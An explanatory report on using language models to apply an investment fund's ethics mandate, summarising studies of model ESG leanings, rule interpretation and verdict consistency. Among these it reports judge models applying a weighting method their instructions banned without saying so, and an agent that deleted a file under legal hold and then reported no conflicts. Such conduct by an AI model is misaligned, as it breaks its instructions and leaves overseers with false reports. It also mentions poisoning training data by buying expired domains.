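OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its gpt-oss-safeguard models. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models where labelled examples are scarce, the subject is nuanced and explanations matter more than speed, conditions that fit an ethics council much better than a large platform.

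### What models believe about ESG

If a model relies on its own leanings, a fund needs to know what they are. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral questions from two existing surveys, one of professional fund managers and one of American retail investors. They told each model to answer as a member of the surveyed group at the time of the survey, and collected 100 answers per question at a low randomness setting.

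| Question | Investors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of environmental and social performance to company value (rank from 1, highest, to 6) | 5.01 | 4.63 |
| Financial importance of greenhouse gas emissions (0–4) | 2.50 | 3.41 |
| Financial importance of how companies treat suppliers (0–4) | 2.31 | 2.36 |
| Unwilling to accept any loss of return for better environmental and social performance | 33% | 0% |
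| Main reason for ESG investing is that "it's the right thing to do" | 24% | 61% |
| Highly concerned about climate change | 49% | 100% |

The first four rows compare the models with fund managers and the last two with retail investors. Retail investors also expected ESG portfolios to return 1.9 percentage points a year less than the market, while the models expected a gap of only 0.2 points.

Li and Yu emphasise that the models' answers are more uniform than people's. This comes partly from the method, since a hundred answers from one model with little randomness are closer to one opinion repeated than to the opinions of a hundred investors. The models also weren't uniform on every question. GPT-5 gave environmental and social performance an average rank of 5.23 and Claude Sonnet 4 put it last every time, so both gave it less weight than the fund managers did. A fund shouldn't assume that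 a newer model shares the models' average leaning.

The researchers also looked for an effect on stock analysts in 32,516 reports from 2023 and 2024. A detector found AI-written text in 105 reports, by 59 of the 811 analysts. After an analyst's first such report, the average ESG score of the companies they rated "buy", as measured by the data company MSCI, rose from 4.17 to 4.52. These analysts' ratings of high-scoring companies also became more optimistic relative to their peers' ratings, by about 0.08 of a step on a five-step scale for each MSCI point.

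That is a small effect in a small group. The researchers controlled for fixed differences between analysts and companies, but analysts chose when to start using AI, and something else in their work may have changed at the same time. The detector also can't identify analysts who used a model for research and wrote the report themselves. The result is reason to check whether a model's summaries influence a fund's staff, but it doesn't show that they do.

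Li and Yu didn't give the models a mandate to apply, so any conclusion about exclusion decisions is an inference from their findings. If a mandate is narrower than a model's leanings, the model would probably flag too many companies, mostly on environmental grounds, where the gap between models and investors was largest. It might flag a mining company whose coal income is just below the threshold. If the mandate is broader than the model's leanings, the model would flag too few companies. For example, it might treat beer as an ordinary product when screening for a religious fund that excludes brewers. These errors would mostly go in one direction, so they wouldn't cancel out across a portfolio.

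A model's own leanings can affect its decisions more when a mandate lists several considerations without saying how to weigh them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested this by having judge models compare answers on five yes-or-no criteria. The instructions allowed them to pick a winner only if no criterion favoured the other answer, and told them to defer if the criteria conflicted. In 577 cases, a model picked a winner that the rule didn't support, and picked it again when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Every time, it chose the answer that won on more criteria, a method the instructions had banned. The Norwegian committee's proposal to let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases could also leave the weighting unclear, and a model might apply its own without disclosing it.

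### Why asking the model is not enough

If an institution asks a model what rules it follows, the answer may not reliably predict what the model does. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their safety policies for 45 kinds of request. A judge model sorted the answers into rules without exceptions, rules with conditions, rules that also depended on how the user phrased the request, and answers too vague to test. Mittal then sent the models real requests in new conversations and compared their behaviour with the stated rules.

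| Model | Behaviour matched the stated rule | Policies too vague to test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 0 |

In most mismatches, a model's stated policy was to always refuse, but it then complied. DeepSeek's policy was to refuse all requests for religious proselytizing, yet it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The post is harmless, and the policy may be less reasonable than the post. The questions asked for a "safety policy", which probably encourages strict answers, and Mittal acknowledges that they may have pushed models towards absolute commitments. DeepSeek was also the judge that classified the policies, although a second judge agreed with 87% of its classifications.

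All four models stated the same type of rule for only five of the 45 kinds of request. An institution that changes models may therefore get different built-in rules, and neither model's description of its rules would be a good substitute for testing its behaviour.

### Do stronger models follow unusual rules?

Many of these failures come from small or old models, and strong current models may do what a prompt tells them, however odd. Some of the best evidence for this is from double-counting experiments by Shao and colleagues, in which two recent commercial models obeyed an instruction that made their answers less accurate. On ModerationBench, adding detailed exceptions to the prompt also made models flag fewer harmless posts. But neither test involved telling a model to permit something it would normally condemn.

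Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, came closer to doing so. They collected 265 images and paired each with several policies, nearly always including at least one that allowed the image and one that blocked it. For example, a medical policy might permit nudity in an educational picture, while a family policy blocks all nudity. A model earns points on their Policy Shift Score, which is out of 100, only by handling such changes in policy correctly.

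| Model | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78% | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51% | 1.6 |

People were right 89% of the time, so the task is feasible. The researchers trained their own small model on matched pairs in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it, much as CoPE learned from contradictory labels. It scored well above the commercial models, which suggests that such training increases policy sensitivity. The commercial models may have been at a disadvantage, since GPT-5.4 and Claude answered in about a second and probably did little reasoning. Reasoning raised the score of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.6 to 29.8.

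*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on policies of about 20 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, named all the violated rules and no others in 54% of conversations when the rules were independent, and in 35% when they had exceptions and conditions. When the researchers rewrote the policies in terms of invented concepts, the figure fell to 13%. The rules kept the same structure, so the models may have been relying on familiar ideas of harm. But invented terms are also harder to read, and people might do worse with them too. The scoring is also stricter than a fund needs, because the fund would exclude a company that breaches three clauses even if the model named only two.

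A model can score well on some other tests without reading the rules. Sadhu and colleagues found that on DynaBench, a common test of guard models with custom policies, a program that only counted words and had no access to the policy could rank a violation above a non-violation 98% of the time.

This evidence suggests that strong models can follow unusual instructions and that reasoning helps, but it is still unclear how reliable they are when a mandate permits what they would normally condemn. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so some of these scores are probably out of date. A fund can test a new model on its own mandate with little effort, since the example with 20 nuclear-weapons producers needs only 60 verdicts, plus a few for the tobacco companies.

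## Interpreting vague terms by wording and by purpose

A model that follows a mandate instead of its own values still has to interpret the mandate's words. Lawyers have two main approaches to interpretation. Textualism goes by what the words would mean to an ordinary reader, while purposivism goes by what the rule's writers were trying to achieve.

Suppose a household bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. Four visitors arrive:

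| Visitor | Breaks the wording | Breaks the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wears dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Wears brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Has very dirty bare feet | No | Yes |
| Has clean bare feet | No | No |

Textualists and purposivists agree about the boots and the clean feet but disagree about the new shoes, which can't dirty the floor, and the dirty feet, which can dirty it but aren't shoes.

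Textualists argue that people can read a rule but can't see what its authors intended, and that a judge who is free to appeal to purpose can justify almost anything. Purposivists reply that no author foresees every case, so a literal reading will sometimes punish harmless conduct and allow harmful conduct. An ethics mandate includes both the text and its purpose, so a model that used only one would get some cases wrong.

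### How people and models decide when the two conflict

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models weigh wording and purpose as people do. Their first experiment had 115 people and four models, each run 240 times. The cases involved four rules, which banned shoes in a home, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that someone had broken the rule.

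Earlier studies had found that models' answers to such cases closely resembled people's, but the cases were already online, so the models might have memorised them. The researchers therefore wrote a matching set after the models' training had ended. In one new case, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. A well-behaved service dog would break the rule's wording without defeating its purpose, and a squawking parrot would do the reverse.

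Wording and purpose both affected the ratings given by people and by all four models, in the old cases and the new ones. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases, where breaking it raised their ratings by 2.8 points, compared with 3.1 in the old ones. The researchers hadn't intended this difference and couldn't explain it. Every model also showed it, which is very unlikely to come from memorised answers to the old cases.

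A second experiment used four newer and cheaper models and varied the instructions and the rating scale. The models' average ratings still correlated strongly with people's, with a median of 0.91. But a high correlation is easier to get than it seems, because wording and purpose agree in half the cases, such as the dirty boots and the clean feet. If people gave the wording about two and a half times as much weight as the purpose, ratings that ignored purpose entirely would still correlate with theirs at about 0.93.

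Cases where wording and purpose conflict are more informative. In an earlier study by Flanagan and colleagues, people who had to answer within four seconds gave purpose more weight than did people who had to wait 15 seconds. Breaking a rule's purpose raised the share who saw a violation by 39 percentage points in the hurried group and 24 in the delayed group. A moderator with a few seconds per post may therefore read a rule differently from a committee that has months to decide.

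Nunes and colleagues gave four models the same cases, with a reminder about the time limit. The models answered with a single number either way, so the reminder couldn't change how long they had to think. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored it. The other two models changed some of their answers, but the difference between the two models was much larger than the effect of the reminder:

| Share of cases judged a violation | Only the wording broken | Only the purpose broken |
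|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, told to hurry | 89% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus, told to wait | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, told to hurry | 54% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, told to wait | 70% | 49% |

Claude almost always interpreted the rules in these cases by their wording, while Gemini was divided between wording and purpose. An institution that switched from one model to the other would change how its rules are interpreted, even if the rules themselves stayed the same.

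These models are old, but the researchers also tested whether more reasoning made a difference in five models released by July 2026. They detected no difference for most of them. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of violating a rule's wording fell from 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high effort, so the model became slightly less literal when it reasoned more.

The experiments show that models can take a rule's purpose into account when it is stated. Each rule had only one purpose, and every case stated it in a sentence, but ethics mandates rarely have a single, stated purpose. The study also measured agreement with the general public, who may be wrong about what a rule requires. The models' ratings varied less than people's, so a model may give a uniform answer to a case on which people are split.

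### Broad and narrow readings of 56 rules

Many mandates use much vaguer words than "shoes". *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude. Under one rule, responses must "minimize existential risks for humanity". Five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters judged whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations complied with each rule.

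The researchers first tested how the models interpret rules by default. They had each model judge the same replies three times: with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and with an instruction to read it broadly. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the verdict given without guidance. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading.

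Whether models leaned toward a broad or narrow reading depended on the rule. They consistently read the rule on existential risks broadly, but most read a rule against toxic, racist and sexist content more narrowly. A fund therefore can't use a single correction for a model's leaning across all its criteria, because the same model may read one too broadly and another too narrowly.

He and colleagues liken the narrow reading to textualism and the broad reading to purposivism, but a rule's purpose can narrow its application as well as broaden it, as in the case of the visitor in new shoes, who is excused. A model that tends to read rules broadly may therefore be stretching their words rather than following their purpose.

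The five models also often disagreed with each other. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equality and one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

The threshold for disagreement was low, at one dissenter out of five, and the test itself probably caused some of the disagreement. Anthropic had written the principles for choosing the better of two responses, and the researchers turned them into absolute requirements. One can compare how well two answers recognise equality, but it is hard to say whether a single answer, such as a soup recipe, "clearly" recognises it.

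The equality rule also shows that differences between narrow and broad readings don't explain all the disagreement. When the researchers gave a single model up to twelve instructions on how to interpret that rule, its verdicts hardly changed. Yet the five models disagreed about the rule more than about almost any other. They must have differed over something else, perhaps over whether the rule applied to the conversation.

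### What interpretive instructions and rewritten rules changed

The twelve instructions came from American legal practice. Two were the narrow and broad readings, and the other ten were more specific principles that courts use, such as that a rule listing some things implicitly excludes others. He and colleagues tested the instructions on the five rules that the models disagreed about most.

Giving no instruction produced the most disagreement, or nearly the most, on all five rules, but the best instruction depended on the rule. Most of the twelve instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only one resolved more disagreements than it created for the rule about humanity's benefit. An institution that tells a model to "follow the spirit of the guidelines" may therefore lead it to apply some rules more consistently and others less consistently.

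The researchers also tried changing the rules themselves. A small model rewrote five rules to reduce disagreement among twelve interpreters, which were really one model following each of the twelve instructions in turn. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among twelve gives about 0.41. The best rewrites brought it close to zero:

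| Subject of the rule | Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | "respect" | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
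| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared these versions thought the rewrites mostly kept the original meaning. But the first three rewrites replace a duty to do something with a ban on doing the opposite. For example, a reply about gardening plainly complies with a ban on promoting torture, even though it doesn't oppose torture. The rewrite removed the disagreement partly by requiring less.

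Some rewrites were much worse. One method gave the rewriting model a few difficult conversations as examples, and the model sometimes tailored the rule to them. It turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". This rule might well score highly for consistency, because it is easy to agree on whether a reply contains a song, but it no longer serves the original rule's purpose.

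He and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not preserve what a rule's authors intended, and they want people to review the results. They tested the rewritten rules on new conversations, but with the same model that had guided the rewriting, so other models might still disagree about the new wording. Even a good rewrite amends the institution's rule. If an engineer edits a criterion to make a model's verdicts more stable, and nobody with authority over the mandate approves the new text, the criterion drifts from the one the institution adopted.

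### GPT against federal judges

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran ran two experiments comparing models with professional judges. The first, reported in *Judge AI* (2025), gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The appeal was drawn from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

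The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, with little success.

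The experiment divided 31 judges among four versions, only about eight per version, so it gives a rough picture of how judges behave. It also used a single case.

The second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the test case, as Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, a driver gives a friend a lift and injures them in an accident. GPT-5 and the judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a precise rule or an open standard.

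GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing between two states' laws at random. According to a passage from the paper quoted on Hacker News, the judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5 followed the law equally often under both.

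The obvious interpretation is that the judges made mistakes. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner said in a lecture that the judges in the accident case were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

The other interpretation is that experienced judges soften the law when applying it would lead to a bad result. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes *Judge AI* as calling the judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength" for this reason. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided like the students, and few people would prefer students as judges. A newspaper column reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be the same thing.

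The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because their inexperience in running trials and assessing witnesses doesn't show that they are worse at applying a precedent. Judges who soften the law on purpose should depart from it mostly in favour of the sympathetic party, while mistakes should go both ways. The war crimes result looks more like deliberate leniency, since sympathy moved the judges, but the factual errors in the accident case look like mistakes.

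Neither experiment shows that models ignore a rule's purpose. A purposivist would also disregard how likeable a defendant is, unless the law's purpose made that relevant. GPT-4o was formalist in the sense that it disregarded sympathy. That is compatible with the results on shoes and dogs, where it did respond to purpose.

An ethics council has less reason than a court to want a decision-maker who departs from the rules. If the council kept a tobacco producer in the fund because the company treats its farmers well, it would go against both the wording and the purpose of the tobacco criterion. But a standard such as "unacceptable risk" was written to leave room for judgment, and a model that applies it with perfect consistency may have replaced that judgment with a simpler test.

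### Answers that depend on how someone asks

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a legal text. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the outcome of the case didn't depend on the answer. He reasoned that models are trained on an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads, so their answers should reflect how people normally use words.

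Critics object to this because models don't always give the same answer, and even a stable answer may not reflect what people mean by a word. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) call these problems the reliability gap and the epistemic gap.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, measured both problems with 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies. They asked 15 models, in nine phrasings, whether the policy covered the loss. Some phrasings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some offered options A and B, and some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policy did or didn't cover the loss. They then compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 people from an earlier study.

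Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer under all nine phrasings. With the plainest phrasing, three models gave the same answer to every scenario, so they can't have been responding to the facts. The researchers warn that a party with a stake in the result could keep rephrasing the question until it got the answer it wanted.

These figures make the best model, GPT-4, look worse than it was. It gave the same answer to all nine phrasings in only five of the 138 scenarios, but to at least seven of the nine in 125. One phrasing asked whether the model disagreed that the person was *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. The people in the study answered only one version of the question, so we don't know how consistent they would have been. Most of the models were small, and the researchers chose ones with little training beyond the basic kind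 to test Newsom's argument about the amount of text.

GPT-4's agreement with people was moderate at best. Its answers to the plainest question matched the majority view in 83% of scenarios, even after the researchers had used people's answers to choose the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority view in 61%.

One case GPT-4 got wrong involved a home insurance policy that covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". A sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The question asked how an ordinary speaker would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is inside the house, but people may have rejected coverage because paint isn't water.

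Models can also learn misleading information during training. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a panellist's warning that someone could influence a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. An insurer or a mining company could easily afford to do this.

Purushothama and colleagues summarise several arguments from supporters of using models for interpretation, who don't claim that models are perfect. Hoffman and Arbel think a model only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, such as dictionaries, from which a judge can pick whichever one suits the preferred result. Newsom later described models as a supplement to traditional tools. Martínez compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and the public on questions from real cases and concluded that it matched the public's consensus at least as well as the courts did.

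Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with a clear public majority 83% of the time. Purushothama and colleagues found the same rate with different data, and they consider an error rate of one in six too high for a court. Martínez compares the error rate with how often judges misjudge ordinary usage, which is the fairer comparison if a judge would otherwise decide by intuition.

Newer models have improved more in consistency than in agreement with people. A follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5's answers were fairly stable across phrasings when it reasoned first, but still didn't correlate well with people's answers. An institution that tests only for consistency would miss this poor correlation.

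Ordinary meaning is often the wrong standard for interpreting an ethics mandate. The preparatory works for the Norwegian guidelines explain some of their terms, so a model could correctly predict what the public understands by "key components" of a nuclear weapon and still misapply the criterion.

### When there is no single right answer

Some critics would object even to a model that never changed its answer and always matched the majority. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that many terms have several legitimate meanings, and that a model that picks one hides the fact that there was a choice. They call this ambiguity collapse.

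Unclear terms can be ambiguous or vague. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it begins to apply. An institution can often remove ambiguity with a definition, but vagueness is harder to remove. For example, a fund that defines environmental harm as damage to ecosystems must still decide how much damage counts as harm.

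In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", because a new law prohibited such books. The Bible contains passages that refer to sex. A librarian might want to know that the Bible is a borderline case and why, but a yes or no answer does not include either.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the same argument to the trampoline. Asking a model what "landscaping" means assumes there is one correct answer. The word could refer to making a garden look better, maintaining plants or reshaping the land. A judge would normally compare these meanings and justify a choice in public, where others can challenge it, whereas the model's answer reads like a fact about English.

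They also criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement among models as noise. If models disagree in 85% of conversations about what benefits humanity, that may be because reasonable people disagree about it too. On this view, rewriting the rule until every model gives the same verdict could make things worse by leading everyone to believe the question has only one answer.

However, someone has to choose a reading, because a fund either owns a company's shares or it doesn't. Committees regularly settle ambiguous terms. Gur-Arieh et al. accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful, and object only when this causes harm, for example by cutting off a debate that people needed to have. He et al. accept that rule-makers sometimes leave terms open for good reasons.

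According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a model differs from a committee in that it applies its choice on a huge scale, people tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable person to hold responsible and no procedure for challenging the result. An institution can address the last two problems by having its committee choose a reading, write it down and give it to the model. The choice then has an author, and others can contest it. This would work for many terms but not all, since a committee can't settle every degree of severity in advance.

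Disagreement can also be useful. CoPE's developers reworded policies and compared the resulting labels to find unclear passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar method from Dave Willner, one of those developers, in which a case goes back to the people who wrote the policy when paraphrases lead to different verdicts. Posner makes a similar point about close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

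### Reading "severe environmental damage"

The Norwegian guidelines cover companies where there is an unacceptable risk that they are responsible for "severe environmental damage". One hypothetical case is a mining company that poisoned a river ten years ago but has since closed the mine, cleaned up what it could and moved into recycling.

The clause's wording supports two literal readings. One is that the company is responsible for severe damage, so the fund should sell its shares. The other is that the clause is about risk, which concerns the future. The clause's purpose more clearly favors keeping the shares, because selling them would not help the fund avoid any future damage. The Council on Ethics does treat the criteria as forward-looking, but a model given only the clause would have to guess this.

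A company might have 30 small quarries, none of which does severe damage on its own but which together are destroying most of what remains of a rare habitat. A model that checks one site at a time would clear the company. A reader who considered the criterion's purpose would probably add the sites together, and the wording allows this because it refers to the company, not to a site. The model would need the facts about all 30 quarries and an instruction to look at the company as a whole.

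Knowing a rule's purpose can also mislead a model if nobody explains how the institution acts on that purpose. A purposivist could reasonably conclude from the changed purpose of the interim guidelines that the threshold is now lower, because raising a concern with a company is a milder step than selling its shares. But the Council plans to keep its old threshold, and a model that didn't know this would start flagging companies that the Council would leave alone.

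Neither the wording of the rule nor its purpose determines how much damage counts as severe. The best guide is the Council's reasoning in past recommendations, such as the one on Eramet. A model would need the full text of these recommendations, because a list of excluded companies doesn't show how much damage the Council considered severe or why.

Some cases will still remain open. An institution could find many of them by having the model judge each company under a narrow and a broad reading of the criterion, as He and colleagues did with their rules. The choice of reading matters only for companies where the two verdicts differ. For those, the committee should get both verdicts and the word or fact that causes the difference. For the company that poisoned the river, the verdict would depend on whether "responsible for" includes damage that has ended.

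## Consistency across runs, phrasings and models

Even when a committee has settled how to read a clause, a model may give the same company different verdicts. The verdict can change when the model runs again on the same input, when someone rewords or rearranges the prompt, when the model has seen other cases first, or when the institution switches to another model. A tester can measure each effect separately by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

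| Source of inconsistency | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Model, prompt and case |
| Rewording or reordering | The phrasing of the instruction or the order of its parts | Model, policy and case |
| Order of cases | Which other cases the model sees first | Model, policy and the case being tested |
| Change of model | The model | Prompt, policy and case |

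### The flip rate

A model's flip rate is the share of its verdicts that change for no relevant reason. The simplest way to measure it is to run the model twice on the same cases. Suppose a model screens 1,000 companies twice with the same prompt and excludes 40 each time. If six companies are excluded only in the first run and six others only in the second, 12 verdicts have changed, and the flip rate is 1.2%.

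Six of the 40 companies on the first list, or 15%, would have stayed in the fund if it had used the second run. The number of exclusions was the same in both runs, so a fund that tracked only the total would not notice the difference. When breaches are rare, the flip rate among flagged companies is more informative than the overall rate.

### Why zero temperature does not guarantee the same verdict

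A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model always picks the word with the highest score, so identical inputs should produce identical outputs.

In practice, the scores a model gives to possible next words can change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Cloud services process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of addition. Some models also route each word through only a few of their internal components, and which components they use can depend on the other requests. If two words have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

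*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) gives these as likely causes but does not test them. The study had four models on Google's cloud service judge which of two chatbot answers was better, ten times for each pair, at temperature zero. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the pairs where its verdict ever changed, so nearly all the instability was in a small group of close cases. These flips mostly averaged out in Gemini's overall ranking of chatbots, but averaging would not correct a mistaken decision to exclude a particular company.

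Models' verdicts are less consistent across runs at higher temperatures. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

An institution can reduce run-to-run variation by running each case several times and taking the majority verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average flip rate was 13.6%, and it took 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs. An ethics council could easily run each company's case 11 times, at least when the case is close. But the majority verdict is only the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Consistent explanations don't prove that a verdict is correct either. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), models moderated posts containing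 slurs three times each, and several models gave essentially identical reasons every time.

### Rewording and reordering

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine models, mostly on judging safety and toxicity. The researchers repeated each question, added a meaningless string of 64 characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. Each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts, averaged over these three tests. The researchers chose cases that models were likely to find difficult, so the rates should be lower on ordinary cases.

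The effect of rewording a prompt is hard to measure because some verdicts would have changed between runs anyway. If a reworded prompt changed 30 verdicts in the example of 1,000 companies, about 12 of those changes could be run-to-run variation, and the other 18 would then be due to the new wording.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) built this correction into a test of 25 models on 880 items. Each model judged every item twice under one instruction and twice under another with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers subtracted each model's agreement with itself under the same wording from its agreement across the two wordings.

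Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest loss, 0.181, came when models rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, meaning that about 18 more ratings in every 100 changed than under simple repetition. The next largest loss was 0.057. The rating task remained the least stable when the researchers reduced its scale to two values, so the number of possible answers doesn't fully explain the instability. An institution should probably expect rewording to change a model's answers more when it asks the model to grade the severity of a violation than when it asks whether a company owns a coal mine.

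The correction can also make an inconsistent model appear unaffected by rewording. If a model's answers to the same prompt often differ, rewording the prompt can't reduce their agreement much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew conclusions only where a model's answers to the same prompt agreed at least 90% of the time.

### How earlier cases affect later ones

Putting many cases in one prompt saves money because the model processes the policy only once, but it also lets one verdict influence the next. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) gave three models the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

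Up to 3.4 of the 6.4 points in that gap could arise because each proposal appeared only once per batch, so the proposals left after a rejection were slightly better on average. But when Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that accounted for each proposal's quality, they still found, for all three language models, that an acceptance made the next proposal less likely to be accepted.

Li and Ding show that shuffling the cases and averaging the results can reliably identify the best proposal, but can give a biased estimate of the difference between two groups, however often one repeats the process. A fund that used such averages to compare mining companies with banks could therefore get a precise but wrong answer. *AMEL* (2026) alternated cases where the expected answer was yes with cases where it was no. The models' answers then didn't drift as the conversation went on, but they still leaned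 towards "no" overall.

Even a correct verdict can cause a later error. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave models queues of ten requests, for example to delete old files. The seventh file was under an active legal hold, so deleting it was wrong. The third file was ordinary in one version of the queue, while in the other the legal department had lifted a hold on it, so deleting it was right.

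Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the most affected model, wrongly carried out the seventh request in 5% of queues when the third item was ordinary and 53% when it was the look-alike. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from under 1% to 23%. All 13 models did worse after the look-alike, though the difference for the least affected model was four errors in 1,536 queues, which could be chance.

The models seem to have copied their earlier action instead of checking the new item's status. When the researchers edited the history so that the model had skipped the look-alike, it became more likely to skip the restricted item too. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, but this also gave the model the answer. One model deleted a file that was still on hold and then reported that it had found no conflicts with legal holds. An auditor reviewing that session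 would find no wrong decision before the deletion.

All 13 models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, and the main tests had step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the effect may be much weaker in the largest models. But a similar situation could easily arise in ethical screening. For example, two clothing companies might both have bought from a factory that used forced labour, and only one has ended the contract. A model that correctly clears that company could then clear the other too. Norway's Council on Ethics investigates similar companies together to keep its findings consistent, but giving a model similar cases in one session may make its findings less consistent. When the researchers had the model check each release again in a fresh conversation, the effect disappeared in six of the seven models tested, though the models also referred more decisions to the user.

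### When past decisions are precedents

Institutions may also show a model earlier decisions on purpose, so that it treats like cases alike. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, separated the influence of the recorded decisions from that of the facts. They gave the model refund requests and similar claims that were close calls under a written policy, each with three past cases.

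In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game after an update removed its online mode. The customer has played for three hours, and the policy guarantees refunds only for under two hours of play. The three past cases were near-copies of this request, each with a changed detail that justified refusal, such as 120 hours of play. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six runs when the past cases were labelled "deny", and in all six when the researchers changed the labels to "approve".

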